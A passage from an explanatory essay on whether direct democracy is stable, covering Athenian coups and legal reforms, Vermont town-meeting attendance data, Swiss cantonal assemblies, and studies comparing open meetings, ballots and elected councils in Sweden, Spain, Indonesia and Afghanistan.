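| 404–403 | The Thirty, then the Ten | Democrats won a civil war |
| 403–322 | The assembly, limited by courts and law-making panels | Macedon imposed its rule |

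The coup of 411 BC began when Alcibiades, an Athenian general who had defected to Sparta, claimed that he could get Persia to pay for the war if Athens replaced its democracy with an oligarchy, the rule of a few. Supporters of oligarchy murdered leading democrats, and the frightened citizens overestimated how many conspirators there were. Aristotle reports that the committee drafting a new constitution first abolished prosecutions for unlawful proposals and threatened to execute anyone who brought one. The assembly then met outside the city, with the upper classes over-represented, and handed power to a council of four hundred.

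Riker's warning that people can also vote on the rules applies here, since Athens lost its legal safeguard just when it needed it. The vote also depended heavily on who was there, and attendance in 411 BC was far from random. Many poorer citizens were at the island of Samos, rowing the fleet, and they rejected the new government and set up a democratic one of their own. If 6,000 of 43,000 citizens attended at random, their vote would differ from that of the whole citizen body by more than two percentage points only about once in a thousand meetings.

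The Athenians deposed the Four Hundred after about four months, after the regime lost a naval battle and then Euboea, an island that Athens relied on for supplies. The next government gave power to the Five Thousand, men who could afford heavy armour, and the full democracy returned within months.

Sparta was largely responsible for the second coup. After Athens surrendered in 404 BC, the Spartan general Lysander called an assembly, surrounded it with soldiers and made it vote thirty oligarchs into power. The Thirty killed at least 1,500 people, according to Aristotle. Democrats seized a stronghold in the countryside, defeated the oligarchs in battle and were back in control by September 403 BC. They then declared an amnesty for almost everyone who had served the oligarchs.

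### The repairs

Between 410 and 399 BC, with a break for the second coup, the Athenians collected and republished their laws. They also began to separate laws, which were general rules, from decrees, which dealt with particular cases. The assembly could still pass decrees by itself, but a decree could no longer contradict a law. To change a law, the assembly had to call on special lawmakers, the *nomothetai*, for final approval.

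Carugati and Ober describe a recent reconstruction by the historian Mirko Canevaro in which this procedure had seven stages. These included a preliminary vote in the assembly, a period when anyone could read the proposal in a public place, readings at later meetings, and the repeal of any existing law that conflicted with the new one. The repeal stage dealt directly with inconsistent policies. The number of stages also made the process hard to manipulate, because a proposer couldn't predict how each body would vote.

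Historians disagree about who the *nomothetai* were. Some think they were jurors drawn by lot, which would mean a second group of citizens could reject what the assembly wanted. Others think they were the assembly itself in a special session, in which case the protection came mainly from delay and publicity.

The other main limit was the *graphe paranomon*, the prosecution of unlawful proposals. Any citizen could accuse a proposer of breaking existing law, even after the assembly had agreed to the proposal, and a jury decided the case. Athens had introduced this procedure between 427 and 415 BC, but it did little good at first, as the Arginusae vote showed. In 355 BC, the assembly accepted a proposal by the politician Androtion to give the outgoing Council its customary crown. The law allowed this only if the Council had built a certain number of warships, and it had built none, so two citizens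 prosecuted Androtion.

Athens limited its majorities without electing a legislature. The several hundred jurors who overruled several thousand voters were ordinary citizens, like the voters themselves. In principle, a modern direct democracy could therefore limit its majorities without a parliament.

It is harder to tell how much the repairs contributed to stability. Carugati and Ober point out that the conditions behind the first collapse returned in the fourth century BC. Athens lost wars in 355 and 338 BC, and rich critics still disliked democracy, yet there was no further coup before the Macedonian conquest. This suggests the repairs helped, but other things had changed too. The Thirty had given oligarchy a terrible reputation, and Macedon didn't insist on installing an oligarchy after its victory in 338 BC, as Sparta had in 404 BC. The unrepaired system had also lasted 97 years before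 its first collapse, longer than the 81 years the repaired one lasted before Macedon ended it.

### How well Madison's argument holds up

Athenian democracy lasted 186 years, including about two years of interruptions. The United States constitution didn't reach that age until 1975. Madison was wrong to think Athens was short-lived. He named Sparta, Rome and Carthage as the only long-lived republics and claimed that none had lacked a senate. He knew that Athens had a council that prepared proposals, but wrongly thought the people elected it.

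Madison also misjudged which faction to fear most. He expected a minority faction to cause trouble but be unable to rule. In Athens, minorities took power in 411 BC through terror and in 404 BC with the backing of a foreign army. They killed far more Athenians than the assembly did after the battle of Arginusae.

The majority also did not confiscate property as he predicted. Every year a chief magistrate began his term by proclaiming that everyone would keep what they owned. Aristotle remarks that victorious democrats in other cities usually redistributed the land, whereas the Athenians of 403 BC used public money to repay a loan that the Thirty had taken from Sparta. The rich paid heavy war taxes, but these took far less from them than dividing up their estates would have.

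Madison's claim about turbulence has more support. The votes on Mytilene and the generals were hasty and cruel, and the second was also illegal. Madison wanted a select body, a senate, to delay such decisions until people calmed down. The Athenians eventually saw much the same problem, but they relied on juries and slower procedures instead.

Some modern historians think much better of the assembly than Madison did. Ober argues in *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens* that the city made good policy because its institutions combined the knowledge of many different citizens. A potter, a sailor and a farmer on the same council would each notice problems that the others missed. The New Republic's *A More Perfect Monument* describes how Ober compared Athens with the about one thousand other Greek city-states on measures such as territory, public building and how widely their coins circulated.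 Athens did extremely well, but it also had silver mines and, for most of the fifth century BC, an empire, so it is difficult to say how much of its success came from democracy.

### Differences from a modern nation

The empire is the easiest of these advantages to assess, because Athens lost it and still kept its democracy going for eighty years. The empire may have helped to establish the system, since tribute from allied cities funded Athenian institutions and gave rich and poor a common interest. Hansen quotes the historian Moses Finley, who thought democracy survived the loss of the empire only because it was already too entrenched for anyone to replace. Hansen replies that democracy became more expensive in the fourth century BC, when Athens no longer had imperial revenue and began paying people to attend the assembly.

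Slavery is a bigger problem for any comparison. Slaves did work that citizens would otherwise have done, which left citizens more time for politics. Because slaves, women and foreigners had no vote, some of the deepest conflicts in Athenian society never reached the assembly. A modern electorate would include people on both sides of such conflicts. A critic of Ober on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, adds that the Athenian franchise favoured people who were likely to know more about politics, and that modern government does far more than voters can keep track of.

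Athenian voters also had unusual experience of government. Athens had 30,000 citizens and 500 council seats, or one seat for every sixty citizens. If a nation of 30 million voters had a council of the same size and replaced all its members every year, only 15,000 people could serve in thirty years, or one voter in 2,000. It would need half a million seats to match the Athenian ratio. A nation could still use juries and councils chosen by lot, but few voters would learn how government works by sitting on one.

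Finally, Athenian voters gathered to hear the same speeches. Six thousand people can meet in one place, but a fifth of a nation of 30 million is six million, which is too many. A national ballot would avoid the pressure of an angry crowd like the one that condemned the generals, but most voters wouldn't have to listen to the other side before voting.

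## New England town meetings and Swiss open-air assemblies: what happens as numbers grow

At first, the Massachusetts Bay Colony in New England made laws in a general assembly open to every freeman, a man the colony had granted full political rights. The colony grew quickly, and many freemen lived too far away to attend. In 1634 they began sending representatives instead, and the neighbouring Plymouth colony made the same change in 1638.

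The towns inside the colony were small enough to keep their own assemblies, and many New England towns still hold them. Unlike Athens, which was a single city, there are hundreds of these towns, ranging from under a hundred voters to several thousand. Their meetings follow similar rules, so we can compare them to see what changes as the number of voters grows.

### How a town meeting works

Most towns hold their main meeting once a year. In Vermont, the town must publish a numbered agenda, called the warning, 30 days ahead. Any registered voter can speak and vote, usually by calling out "yea" or "nay". The voters set the budget and choose the town's officers, including a few selectmen who run the town until the next meeting. The state legislature decides everything beyond the town's powers.

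*What If We Held a Democracy; Would Anyone Come?*, a manuscript chapter by the political scientist Frank Bryan, describes a typical meeting in the town of Walden on 1 March 1977. About 115 people met in the fire station, and 61 spoke. They approved $417,446 for the school in five minutes, then took 19 minutes to refuse the selectmen a $20,000 loader. The longest debate lasted 21 minutes and was about whether to exempt alternative energy improvements from property tax.

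Debate sometimes changes the result. *Attendance*, another of Bryan's chapters, includes a resident's account of a meeting in Thetford, where voters had to choose between repairing an old covered bridge and building a concrete one. A leading townsman read out the price of each timber the repair would need, and people began to waver. Then a sawmill worker quoted a lower price for every item from memory. The town voted 121 to 21 to keep the bridge. People voting at home might have seen only the first prices.

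### Thirty years of counting heads

Bryan taught at the University of Vermont and sent his students out every March to record town meetings. His *Real Democracy* (2003) draws on about 1,500 meetings in 210 towns, at which 63,140 people took part 238,603 times. The students counted attendance four times at each daytime meeting and three times at each evening one, and noted who spoke and how often.

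Across 1,435 town meetings between 1970 and 1998, attendance at the highest count of the day averaged 137 people, about 20% of a town's registered voters. The highest turnout was in Newark in 1974, when 94 of 130 voters came. The lowest was in Jericho, which had moved its meeting to a Saturday in the school holidays. Attendance there fell from an average of 190 to 31, less than 1% of voters, and those who came in 1998 voted to move the meeting back to Tuesday.

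Attendance fell steadily with size. Daytime and evening meetings differed by only a few points, so each row below gives the two averages as a range.

| Registered voters in the town | Share who attended |
|---|---|
| Under 250 | 34–37% |
| 250–499 | 24–28% |
| 500–749 | 20–22% |
| 750–999 | 14–17% |
| 1,000–1,499 | 12–15% |
| 1,500–2,499 | 10–11% |
| 2,500 or more | 6–9% |

Bryan measured how much of the variation between meetings town size could explain, on a scale from 0%, where knowing a town's size doesn't help predict its attendance, to 100%, where it predicts attendance perfectly. He tried both a straight line, in which every extra 100 voters lowers attendance by the same amount, and a logarithmic curve, in which every doubling does. On the curve, growing from 200 voters to 400 has the same effect as growing from 2,000 to 4,000. *Participation by Meeting Size* gives the results, including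 those for speaking.

| What size predicts | Explained by a straight line | Explained by a logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Number attending, from number of voters in town (rises) | 33% | 42% |
| Share attending, from number of voters in town (falls) | 42% | 58% |
| Number who speak, from number attending (rises) | 17% | 23% |
| Share who speak, from number attending (falls) | 47% | 57% |

The curve fits better because attendance falls steeply among small towns and then levels off. For a single cause, 58% is a lot. Bryan compares it with a well-known study of American citizens, in which income, education and occupation together explained 14% of the differences in how much people took part in politics. Those advantages didn't seem to raise attendance in Vermont's towns. Among the 70 towns his students visited in 1992, the two with the highest attendance had about half the share of college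 graduates found in the two with the lowest.

Bryan's own explanation is that each person has less influence in a larger group. If so, attendance should track one of two measures of influence. The first, a voter's share of the total vote, falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters and explained 43% of the variation in attendance. The second, the chance of casting the deciding vote, falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, and explained 52%. But influence can't fully explain attendance, because about 60% of eligible voters in the same towns turned out for ordinary elections, in which one vote was far less likely to matter. Voting in an election takes a few minutes, while an average daytime town meeting lasts almost four hours.

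Town size also leaves much of the variation in attendance unexplained. The ski resort of Stowe, one of the largest towns Bryan followed, had about 300 people at its meetings, about 50% more than its size predicted. St. George, a small commuter town, averaged 64, though its size predicted more than 90.

Meeting more often doesn't necessarily lower attendance. Bryan cites reports that assemblies in Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements of about 500 people, drew around 35% of members in the 1980s even though they met three times a month. He would predict similar attendance in a Vermont town of the same size that met once a year. He warns that the comparison is strained, and kibbutz members shared far more of their lives and property than Vermont townspeople did.

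*Democracy as Public Talk*, a third chapter by Bryan, reports that on average 46% of the people at daytime meetings spoke, and 39% at evening meetings, which were shorter. The share falls as the meeting grows, perhaps because each person has less time to speak. If everyone spoke for an equal time at a daytime meeting of average length, 228 minutes, 100 people would have about two minutes each and 1,000 people would have 14 seconds.

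### Extending the curve to a city of a million

A straight line fitted to 200 of Bryan's town meetings starts at 29.4% attendance and falls one percentage point for every 100 registered voters. It reaches zero at just under 3,000 voters. For a city with a million voters it predicts an attendance of about minus 10,000%, which is impossible, so the line can't be used to estimate attendance in a place that large.

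The logarithmic curve gives impossible results for large electorates, although it looks more sensible. One that roughly matches the averages above gives 16% at 1,000 voters and falls six points with every doubling, so it reaches zero at about 6,300 voters. A million voters is almost ten doublings from 1,000, so the prediction for the city is minus 44%.

Bryan wanted a formula that fitted his theory of influence. For towns with more than 345 registered voters, he settled on this one, where *N* is the number of registered voters:

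percentage attending = (0.985 + 41.126/√*N* − 310.696/*N*)⁴

Together with a similar formula for smaller towns, it also explains 58% of the variation. The table compares it with the logarithmic curve.

| Registered voters | Logarithmic curve | Bryan's formula | People present under Bryan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | 30% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 15% | 150 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 6% | 240 |
| 100,000 | −24% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
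| 1,000,000 | −44% | 1.1% | 11,000 |

For towns with 250 to 4,000 voters, the two formulas never differ by more than about three percentage points, so we can hardly tell from Bryan's data which is better. For a city of a million, Bryan's formula predicts a crowd of 11,000 and the other predicts a negative number. Bryan's formula stays positive only because of its shape. As *N* grows, its two fractions shrink to almost nothing, leaving 0.985⁴ percent, or about 0.94%. The formula therefore predicts that 290,000 people would attend a single meeting in a nation of 30 million voters, but no evidence about nations went into that prediction.

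Bryan's formula predicts attendance poorly even in Vermont today. In 2019 students again counted attendance in 16 towns, the news site VTDigger reported. Williston, with 9,300 registered voters, had 87 people at its meeting, but the formula predicts 335. Tiny Belvidere had 31 people, or 13.5% of its voters, but the formula for small towns predicts about 31%. A year earlier, the highest attendance in any of 31 towns was 25%, according to Vermont Business Magazine (2018).

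These are signs of a general decline. Vermont Public's *As Attendance Declines, Communities Search for Ways to Boost Town Meeting* (2015) put average attendance at 11% of registered voters, about half the level in Bryan's study. One suggested reason is that the state has taken over questions that towns used to decide. Even in Stowe, where attendance was once high for the town's size, it fell from an average of 370 people in 1998–2008 to 159 in a later year, according to Seven Days' *Diminishing Democracy?*. The people who still come seem as willing to talk as ever, and in Belvidere in 2018, 72% of those attending spoke.

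Attendance can also be a misleading measure of participation, as it was in Williston. The town decides most questions by ballot the next day, so its meeting was for information only and lasted half an hour, which gave voters little reason to go.

Shelburne did the same in 1992. At most 138 people, 3% of its registered voters, came to the meeting to discuss the budget. The next day 1,290 people, or 30%, voted on it. About nine times as many people took part in deciding the same budget when it took only a few minutes. The Swiss municipality of Glarus has a similar gap. Gemeinde Glarus' *Protokoll zur Gemeindeversammlung 1/2026* (2026) records about 300 people at the June 2026 assembly, while the municipality's record of a national vote that March (2026) shows 3,835 returned ballot papers. This comparison is weaker because the questions were different.

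Bryan's curve therefore measures how many people will give up an evening or a working day to sit in a hall. Mass voting takes each person much less time, and that time doesn't grow with the number of voters. Low attendance in large towns is a strong argument against governing a nation by assembly, but it is weak evidence about turnout in a mass vote. We also can't infer from a good turnout for one budget ballot a year how many people would vote on 200 laws. And most of the 1,290 people who voted in Shelburne hadn't heard the debate.

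### Who comes, and who keeps quiet

Low attendance would matter less for policy if the people who came were a fair sample of the town. Rolheiser and Saiz, in *Is Participatory Democracy Representative?*, tested this by handing out questionnaires at town meetings in six Massachusetts towns in 2013. About 2% of the adults in these towns came (1,235 of 64,064), so roughly 1% could decide a vote.

| | People at the meetings | All adults in the towns |
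|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 94.5% | 69.8% |
| Married | 86% | 60% |
| Work for the municipality | 15.2% | 6.8% |

The people who came were also older but, judging by home values, about as wealthy as others in the same town. There was no clear difference between the numbers of men and women.

Sixty per cent of those who returned the questionnaire had attended all of the last six annual meetings. These regulars had lived in town for 30 years on average, and half had served on a town board or committee. If the answers are representative, the regulars were 1.2% of adults but a majority at every meeting. This may overstate their share, because only 27% of the people at the meetings returned the questionnaire, and regulars were probably more likely to do so.

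Such a group can come to hold most of the power without anyone having planned it, because everyone else stays at home. Low attendance also means that anyone who brings a few rows of supporters can swing a vote. At one of the meetings, Rolheiser and Saiz saw a developer arrive with a group of his workers just before a vote on rezoning his land, and leave soon afterwards. Saiz had earlier found that municipal workers earn more in towns governed by town meeting than in towns with representative government, as we'd expect if they turn up to vote on their employer's budget.

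People can attend a meeting and still have little say in it. In *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge studied a small Vermont town she called Selby. Many residents told her they dreaded the arguments at town meeting or were afraid of looking foolish in front of their neighbours. Some kept quiet and others stopped going. Residents who were older, better off, long established or living in the village tended to have more influence than newcomers and poorer people from the outlying roads. People also tried to settle disputes privately beforehand to avoid fighting in public.

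An assembly like this can look more united than it is. Mansbridge thought face-to-face meetings suited groups whose members mostly wanted the same things, because talking helped them find out what those things were. When interests conflict, a secret ballot better protects people who would be afraid to raise their hands. In that respect a mass vote could be fairer than a town meeting, though voters lose the discussion.

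### Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden

Two Swiss cantons, Glarus (about 41,000 inhabitants) and Appenzell Innerrhoden (about 16,000), still hold a *Landsgemeinde*, an outdoor assembly of the canton's voters, every spring. (A canton is roughly equivalent to an American state.) According to DeFacto (2023), a Swiss site for political research, thousands attend, and these are probably the largest citizens' assemblies in the world. If 5,000 people came in Glarus, they would be about one inhabitant in eight, a much higher turnout than Bryan's formula gives for an electorate of that size. But a canton decides more than a Vermont town does, and the assembly is also a public festival.

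Voters in Appenzell Innerrhoden fill more posts than those in any other canton, while Glarus puts the most policy questions to its citizens. The 2026 agenda in Glarus included changes to the hunting and health insurance laws and 1.4 million francs for planning new offices (Kanton Glarus, *Memorial für die Landsgemeinde*). Elections can be a formality. In 2025, several judges in Glarus took office because nobody else had been nominated (Kanton Glarus, *Landsgemeinde 2025*, 2025).

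Voters in Glarus hold up a coloured card, and the chairman judges by eye which side has more, according to Visit Glarnerland's *Glarner Landsgemeinde Programm* (2025). If nobody asks to speak on a proposal, it passes without a vote. Judging by eye is quick, but it makes close results doubtful. If 5,000 people split 51% to 49%, the sides differ by only 100 cards, and a second look at the same crowd could easily reverse the decision. Everyone can also see how their neighbours vote, so the pressures Mansbridge described may well exist in Glarus too.

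Unlike voters in most referendums, citizens in Glarus can change a proposal before voting on it, and any of them can submit one without collecting signatures. This gives the people who draft the laws less control over the agenda. In 2006 the canton's government wanted to merge 25 municipalities into ten. One citizen proposed three, and the assembly agreed. Opponents forced a special assembly the following year, but it confirmed the decision by a large majority, although McKelvey's theorem might lead us to expect a reversal once opponents had regrouped.

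Glarus nevertheless has an elected parliament, which debates every item first. The official booklet sent to each voter's household explains the proposals on the basis of the parliament's work. Citizens therefore start from texts that full-time officials and elected members have already checked against existing law. In a full direct democracy, someone else would have to do this checking.

Both cantons are also subject to federal authority. In April 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted again to keep women out of their assembly, and seven months later Switzerland's highest court overruled them. Three other cantons replaced their assemblies with ballot-box voting later in the 1990s.

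## Villages and small towns where direct and representative rule were compared

The towns and cantons that still hold assemblies are not a random selection. They may be smaller, more rural or more united than those that switched to elected councils, and any of these differences could also affect their policies. Suppose that ten farming villages with few poor families keep their open meetings and spend 5 per head on poor relief, while ten factory villages with many poor families elect councils and spend 10. The factory villages might have spent 10 under either system, so the difference may come from poverty rather than from how the villages are governed.

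A fair comparison needs places that got their system for a reason unrelated to everything else about them. If a coin toss decides whether each of 200 villages holds a ballot, about half of the villages with factories will hold one. Governments seldom choose a system of government at random, but some have laws that tie the form of local government to population. If a village must elect a council once it has more than 1,500 inhabitants, a village of 1,510 has to have one and a village of 1,490 doesn't, even though a difference of twenty people hardly affects anything else.

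Economists use such rules through a method called regression discontinuity. They plot an outcome such as spending against population, fit one line to the places just below the threshold and another to those just above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. If spending only rises gradually with population, the lines will slope but meet. The method fails if some other rule changes at the same population, or if places can choose which side of the threshold to be on.

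### Open meetings and elected councils

In 1919, Sweden gave almost all adults an equal vote in local affairs. Before that, people who paid more local tax had more votes, and in 1871 one person held a majority of the votes in each of 54 local governments. The new law required any place with more than 1,500 inhabitants to elect a council. Smaller places could do the same or keep their town meetings, which were held at least three times a year. Both kinds of local government taxed incomes and paid for schools and poor relief.

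Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom (2014), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation*, compared Swedish local governments in the years up to 1938. They found that places governed by town meetings spent 40–60% less on public welfare than similar places governed by elected councils.

That figure takes an extra step to calculate, because smaller places could choose between a town meeting and a council. In a 2013 draft of the same paper, Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom report that welfare spending was about 10% lower just below the threshold than just above it. But only about one in six of the places just below it had a town meeting. The rest had councils, like the places above it. If the form of government caused the whole gap, the places with town meetings must have spent roughly half as much on welfare as they would have under a council.

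Swedish councils near the threshold couldn't falsify their population counts, because the state church kept the registers. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom also repeated the analysis using each place's population in 1918, before anyone knew where the threshold would be. A place above 1,500 that year had to keep its council for five years even if it shrank. The effect was about as large as in the original analysis, although the two shared at most 23% of their observations. Before 1919, places on either side of the threshold had been similar in land area, tax base, left-wing vote and most other respects.

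Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom think the cause was elite capture, in which a small group with money or status steers public decisions in its own favour even though everyone has an equal vote. Town meetings made this easier in several ways. The chairman, often one of the local elite, served for four years and decided how to word each proposal. Voters first called out "yes" or "no". Anyone could then demand a secret ballot, but a farm labourer might not want to ask for one in front of his employer. There were also no parties to organise poorer voters. Attendance averaged 14% at the meetings that recorded it, while turnout in most council elections was above 50%.

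How councils spent the extra money supports this explanation. It went on relief that people received at home, much of it for unemployed workers, who could vote and often belonged to trade unions. Spending on poorhouses, whose residents had no vote until 1945, was no higher under councils. Party competition also mattered, as councils with several parties spent 18% more on welfare than those with one. In 19% of council elections only one party stood, and in a few places a single man turned up to vote in 1919 because the local elite had already settled the result.

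This evidence is weaker than the spending estimate. Nobody assigned the number of parties by a threshold or a lottery, so places with several parties may have differed in other ways. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom also had no systematic data on who held power locally. Labourers may have been too busy to attend the meetings, and the better-off could then have outvoted them without intimidating anyone.

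Spain has used a similar rule for much smaller places. From 1987 to 2011, municipalities with at least 100 inhabitants elected a council, and those with fewer than 100 governed themselves through an open meeting, the *concejo abierto*. Between about 600 and 830 municipalities used the open meeting at any one time. Their residents elected a mayor to chair the meetings but approved the budget and most other important decisions themselves.

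Few people came to these meetings either. Sanz (2017), in *Direct Democracy and Government Size*, found attendance records for 11 municipalities in one province, where an average of 11.6% of voters attended. In a municipality with 90 voters, that would be about ten people. Other voters had given someone else their vote, which brought the share represented to 43.7%. The law let one person vote on behalf of up to a third of the citizens, so in principle two people could have controlled a majority.

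Some Spanish mayors helped their villages reach the 100-inhabitant threshold by persuading people with two homes to register there. These people could in practice choose where to register. A council is easier to run than a series of open meetings, and it creates five political posts instead of one. The villages just above 100 therefore included some with unusually persuasive mayors, who might have spent money differently under either system.

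To deal with this, Sanz compared each municipality with itself before and after it changed systems, still concentrating on places near the threshold. There were 513 changes, most of them to open meetings as villages lost people. Comparing each village with itself removes the effect of any lasting difference between villages, but the estimate would still be wrong if something else tended to change at the same time, such as the mayor. The result held when Sanz left out the villages closest to 100 residents, where the recruiting was concentrated.

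Open meetings reduced spending by almost 8%, or about €57 per head. They reduced revenue by a similar amount, so deficits stayed the same. Spending and revenue were no more volatile than under councils. These are the most useful results from Spain on the question of stability. Villagers who controlled their own budget didn't reverse themselves more often than councillors did, or vote for services while refusing to pay for them.

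Sanz attributes the lower spending to the way elections bundle issues together. Suppose that 70 of a village's 100 voters care mainly about whether to allow a wind farm and are evenly split over it, while the other 30 are hunters who will vote for anyone who promises them a new lodge. Both candidates for mayor promise the lodge, because neither can win without the hunters. The village gets its lodge whoever wins, although 70 people would rather not pay for it. At an open meeting, the lodge is voted on separately and loses 70 to 30. Consistent with this explanation, spending under councils didn't depend on which party was in charge.

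Local governments run by open meetings spent less in both countries. If these explanations are right, a rich minority in Sweden blocked spending that the majority wanted, while in Spain the majority stopped a minority from spending the majority's money. Sanz considers elite capture unlikely in modern Spain but can't rule it out. To tell which explanation is right, we'd need to know what most residents wanted before the decision, and neither study measured that.

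### Ballots and meetings

In Indonesia and Afghanistan, researchers asked villagers what they wanted, then used a lottery to decide how each village would choose projects such as roads, wells and irrigation. The Afghan villages were about to receive money for these projects, and the Indonesian villages were about to apply for it. In both countries, some villages chose by secret ballot, with every adult entitled to vote. The others chose at a meeting, where in practice a small group of representatives or council members decided.

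Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, ran the Indonesian experiment in 49 villages. Ballots were held in 17 of them and meetings in the other 32. A typical meeting drew about 48 people, many of them officials or representatives of hamlets (the small settlements that make up a village). The ballots drew 807 people on average, or 79% of eligible voters. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, ran an experiment in 250 Afghan villages. Half held ballots, in which about 60% of adults voted. The other half held meetings that were open to everyone and drew about a third of adults, but an elected council made the final decision. Among the villagers who came, only one in eight men and one in twenty women expressed an opinion.

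Each Indonesian village chose one project for the village as a whole and another that only women could decide on. This is how the choices divided:

| Type of project | Village project, by ballot | Village project, by meeting | Women's project, by ballot | Women's project, by meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 59% | 61% | 47% | 32% |
| Water or sanitation | 12% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Irrigation | 24% | 19% | 12% | 29% |
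| Other | 6% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

The ballot had almost no effect on the type of village project. The differences for the women's projects look larger, but only 17 villages held ballots, so each village counts for about six percentage points, and Olken could not rule out chance.

The villagers cared more about where a project was built than what it was. Nearly everyone Olken interviewed would have preferred a second-rate project in their own hamlet to their favourite project in another one. That makes the choice much like dividing 100 dollars, where a majority can always gain from a new division. The villages avoided a cycle because they voted once and the project with the most votes won. The largest hamlets didn't dominate, and smaller hamlets won village projects more often than they did when meetings made the choice. Olken suggests that large hamlets tried to win alone, while small ones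 saw that they needed allies.

Elites lost some influence in Indonesia, but only over the women's projects. These went to poorer hamlets more often when women voted by ballot, which suggests that poorer women had gained influence. Yet the type of project moved slightly closer to what village leaders wanted, often a road. This is probably because the ballot changed only the final choice. Each hamlet still nominated its project at a small meeting, and leaders may have dominated those meetings most in the poorest hamlets. Poor women could then vote for a project near their homes but may have had little say in what it was.

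Leaders could also influence a ballot by bargaining. One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to get a project for a hamlet whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned there would be a ballot instead, he persuaded a second hamlet to vote for that project by promising to lobby for a road there later.

In Afghanistan, the ballots weakened elites more clearly. Before the experiment, Beath and colleagues asked ordinary men, male leaders and influential women in each village which project they preferred. The projects that villages scheduled to build first matched the preferences of the leaders and influential women less often after a ballot than after a meeting. Beath and colleagues conclude in the 2017 published version that ballots reduced elites' influence over both the type of project and its location.

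It is less clear who gained that influence. The chosen projects didn't match ordinary men's preferences significantly more often after a ballot. Perhaps ordinary women gained it, since they could vote, but the researchers couldn't afford to survey them beforehand. They also surveyed only ten men per village, which may have been too few to detect a small change.

People were happier with ballots in both countries. In Indonesia, the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher after a ballot than after a meeting, and 84% of villagers said they would contribute labour to it, compared with 70% after a meeting. Satisfaction rose even for the village projects, which had hardly changed, so better projects can't explain the increase. Men were no happier with the women's projects, on which they had no vote. Taking part therefore seems to have made people more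 satisfied, at least for a few months. Olken warns that this might wear off if voters noticed the results had not changed.

In the Afghan survey, about a year after work began on the projects, villagers who had voted by ballot still had a higher opinion of their leaders and the local economy. But the 2017 version contains no systematic evidence that their projects did more good. A popular decision can make a system more stable, because people who accept a result are less likely to overturn it, but its popularity is poor evidence that it was a good decision.

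### Why the findings differ

"Direct democracy" means different things in these four studies. In Sweden and Spain it meant open meetings, while in Indonesia and Afghanistan it meant voting by ballot. Meetings in those last two countries counted as representative rule.

| Country | Direct democracy | Compared with | Main difference under direct democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open meeting | Elected council | 40–60% less spending on welfare |
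| Spain | Open meeting | Elected council | Almost 8% less spending, same deficits |
| Indonesia | Secret ballot | Meeting dominated by representatives | Same types of village project, happier villagers |
| Afghanistan | Secret ballot | Meeting led by an elected council | Less elite influence, happier villagers |

The Swedish and Afghan results are therefore more consistent than they seem. In both countries, elites apparently had more influence when a minority of adults met in a room than when a majority voted in secret. If this explains the results, mass voting would be less open to this kind of elite capture than a town meeting is. However, none of the four studies compared a mass vote with an elected parliament, the comparison that matters most for full direct democracy.

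The two experiments differ on whether ballots change what a village builds. This may be partly chance, because Olken had only 49 villages and could have missed a small effect. It may also be that the men who ran Indonesian villages dealt with each other every year, so they could trade this year's project for next year's, as the village head did. Afghan villagers didn't know whether they would receive a second grant, so they had much less reason to rely on a promise about the next project. In a nation that voted every month, organised groups would have many chances to make such deals.

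Neither experiment gave voters control of the agenda. In Afghanistan, the elected council drew up the list of projects in every village, whether or not a ballot followed. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, but it didn't let them add projects to the list. Of the men interviewed, 40% said the list had left out something important, and the share was the same after ballots as after meetings.

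The effect on spending also depends on what local governments pay for. Poor relief was a large part of Swedish local budgets, so a cut hurt the poor, while Spanish villages paid for things like street lighting, rubbish collection and festivals. Direct democracy can also increase spending, as it did in research Sanz cites on German local governments.

### From 1,500 people to 15 million

Regression discontinuity is convincing because it compares places of almost the same size, but for that reason it can't show how an effect changes with size. The Swedish estimate applies to places with about 1,500 inhabitants. We can't tell from it how a council would have changed a village of 300, let alone a nation of 15 million, which is 10,000 times as large as the places at the threshold.

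A lottery doesn't solve this problem either. It shows what ballots did in those 49 or 250 villages, but whether they would do the same elsewhere depends on whether the same causes are present. Some would clearly be missing from a national mass vote. An employer can see how his labourers vote in a village hall, but not when millions of people vote by secret ballot. The low attendance that helped Swedish elites comes from holding meetings and gets worse as towns grow, whereas a mass vote takes each person only a few minutes.

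Direct votes would also work less well in a large electorate for other reasons. Beath and colleagues argue that ignorance was not a serious problem for Afghan voters because the projects were local, villagers could discuss them beforehand, and there were no mass media or special-interest groups to distort the choice. Few voters know as much about a pension reform as a villager knows about which road floods in spring, and most of what they hear about the reform comes from the media and from groups with a stake in the result.

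The villages and towns also had less to decide. Afghan villagers typically chose from a list of about five projects, paid for with outside money. Indonesian villages only made proposals, and a forum of representatives from several villages decided which ones to fund. In Spain, transfers from higher levels of government covered nearly half of all municipal spending, and national law limited local taxes.

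Even the encouraging result on Spanish deficits may depend on the villagers having approved a budget at a meeting, where somebody could point out that a new road would mean a higher property tax. A nation that voted separately on each tax and spending programme would not have that check.

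## Switzerland: frequent national votes beside a parliament

Switzerland has come closer than any other nation to governing by mass vote. More than five million citizens can take part, and Swiss voters have gone to the ballot box 330 times since 1848, according to the federal government's *Past votes*. They decide on taxes, treaties and the constitution, which are harder questions than the roads and wells of the village experiments. But Switzerland also has an elected two-chamber parliament, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *My Swiss Democracy Passport* (2025), calls the country a representative democracy with strong direct rights. Its stability could therefore come from the voters, from the parliament or from how the two affect each other.

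### How the votes work

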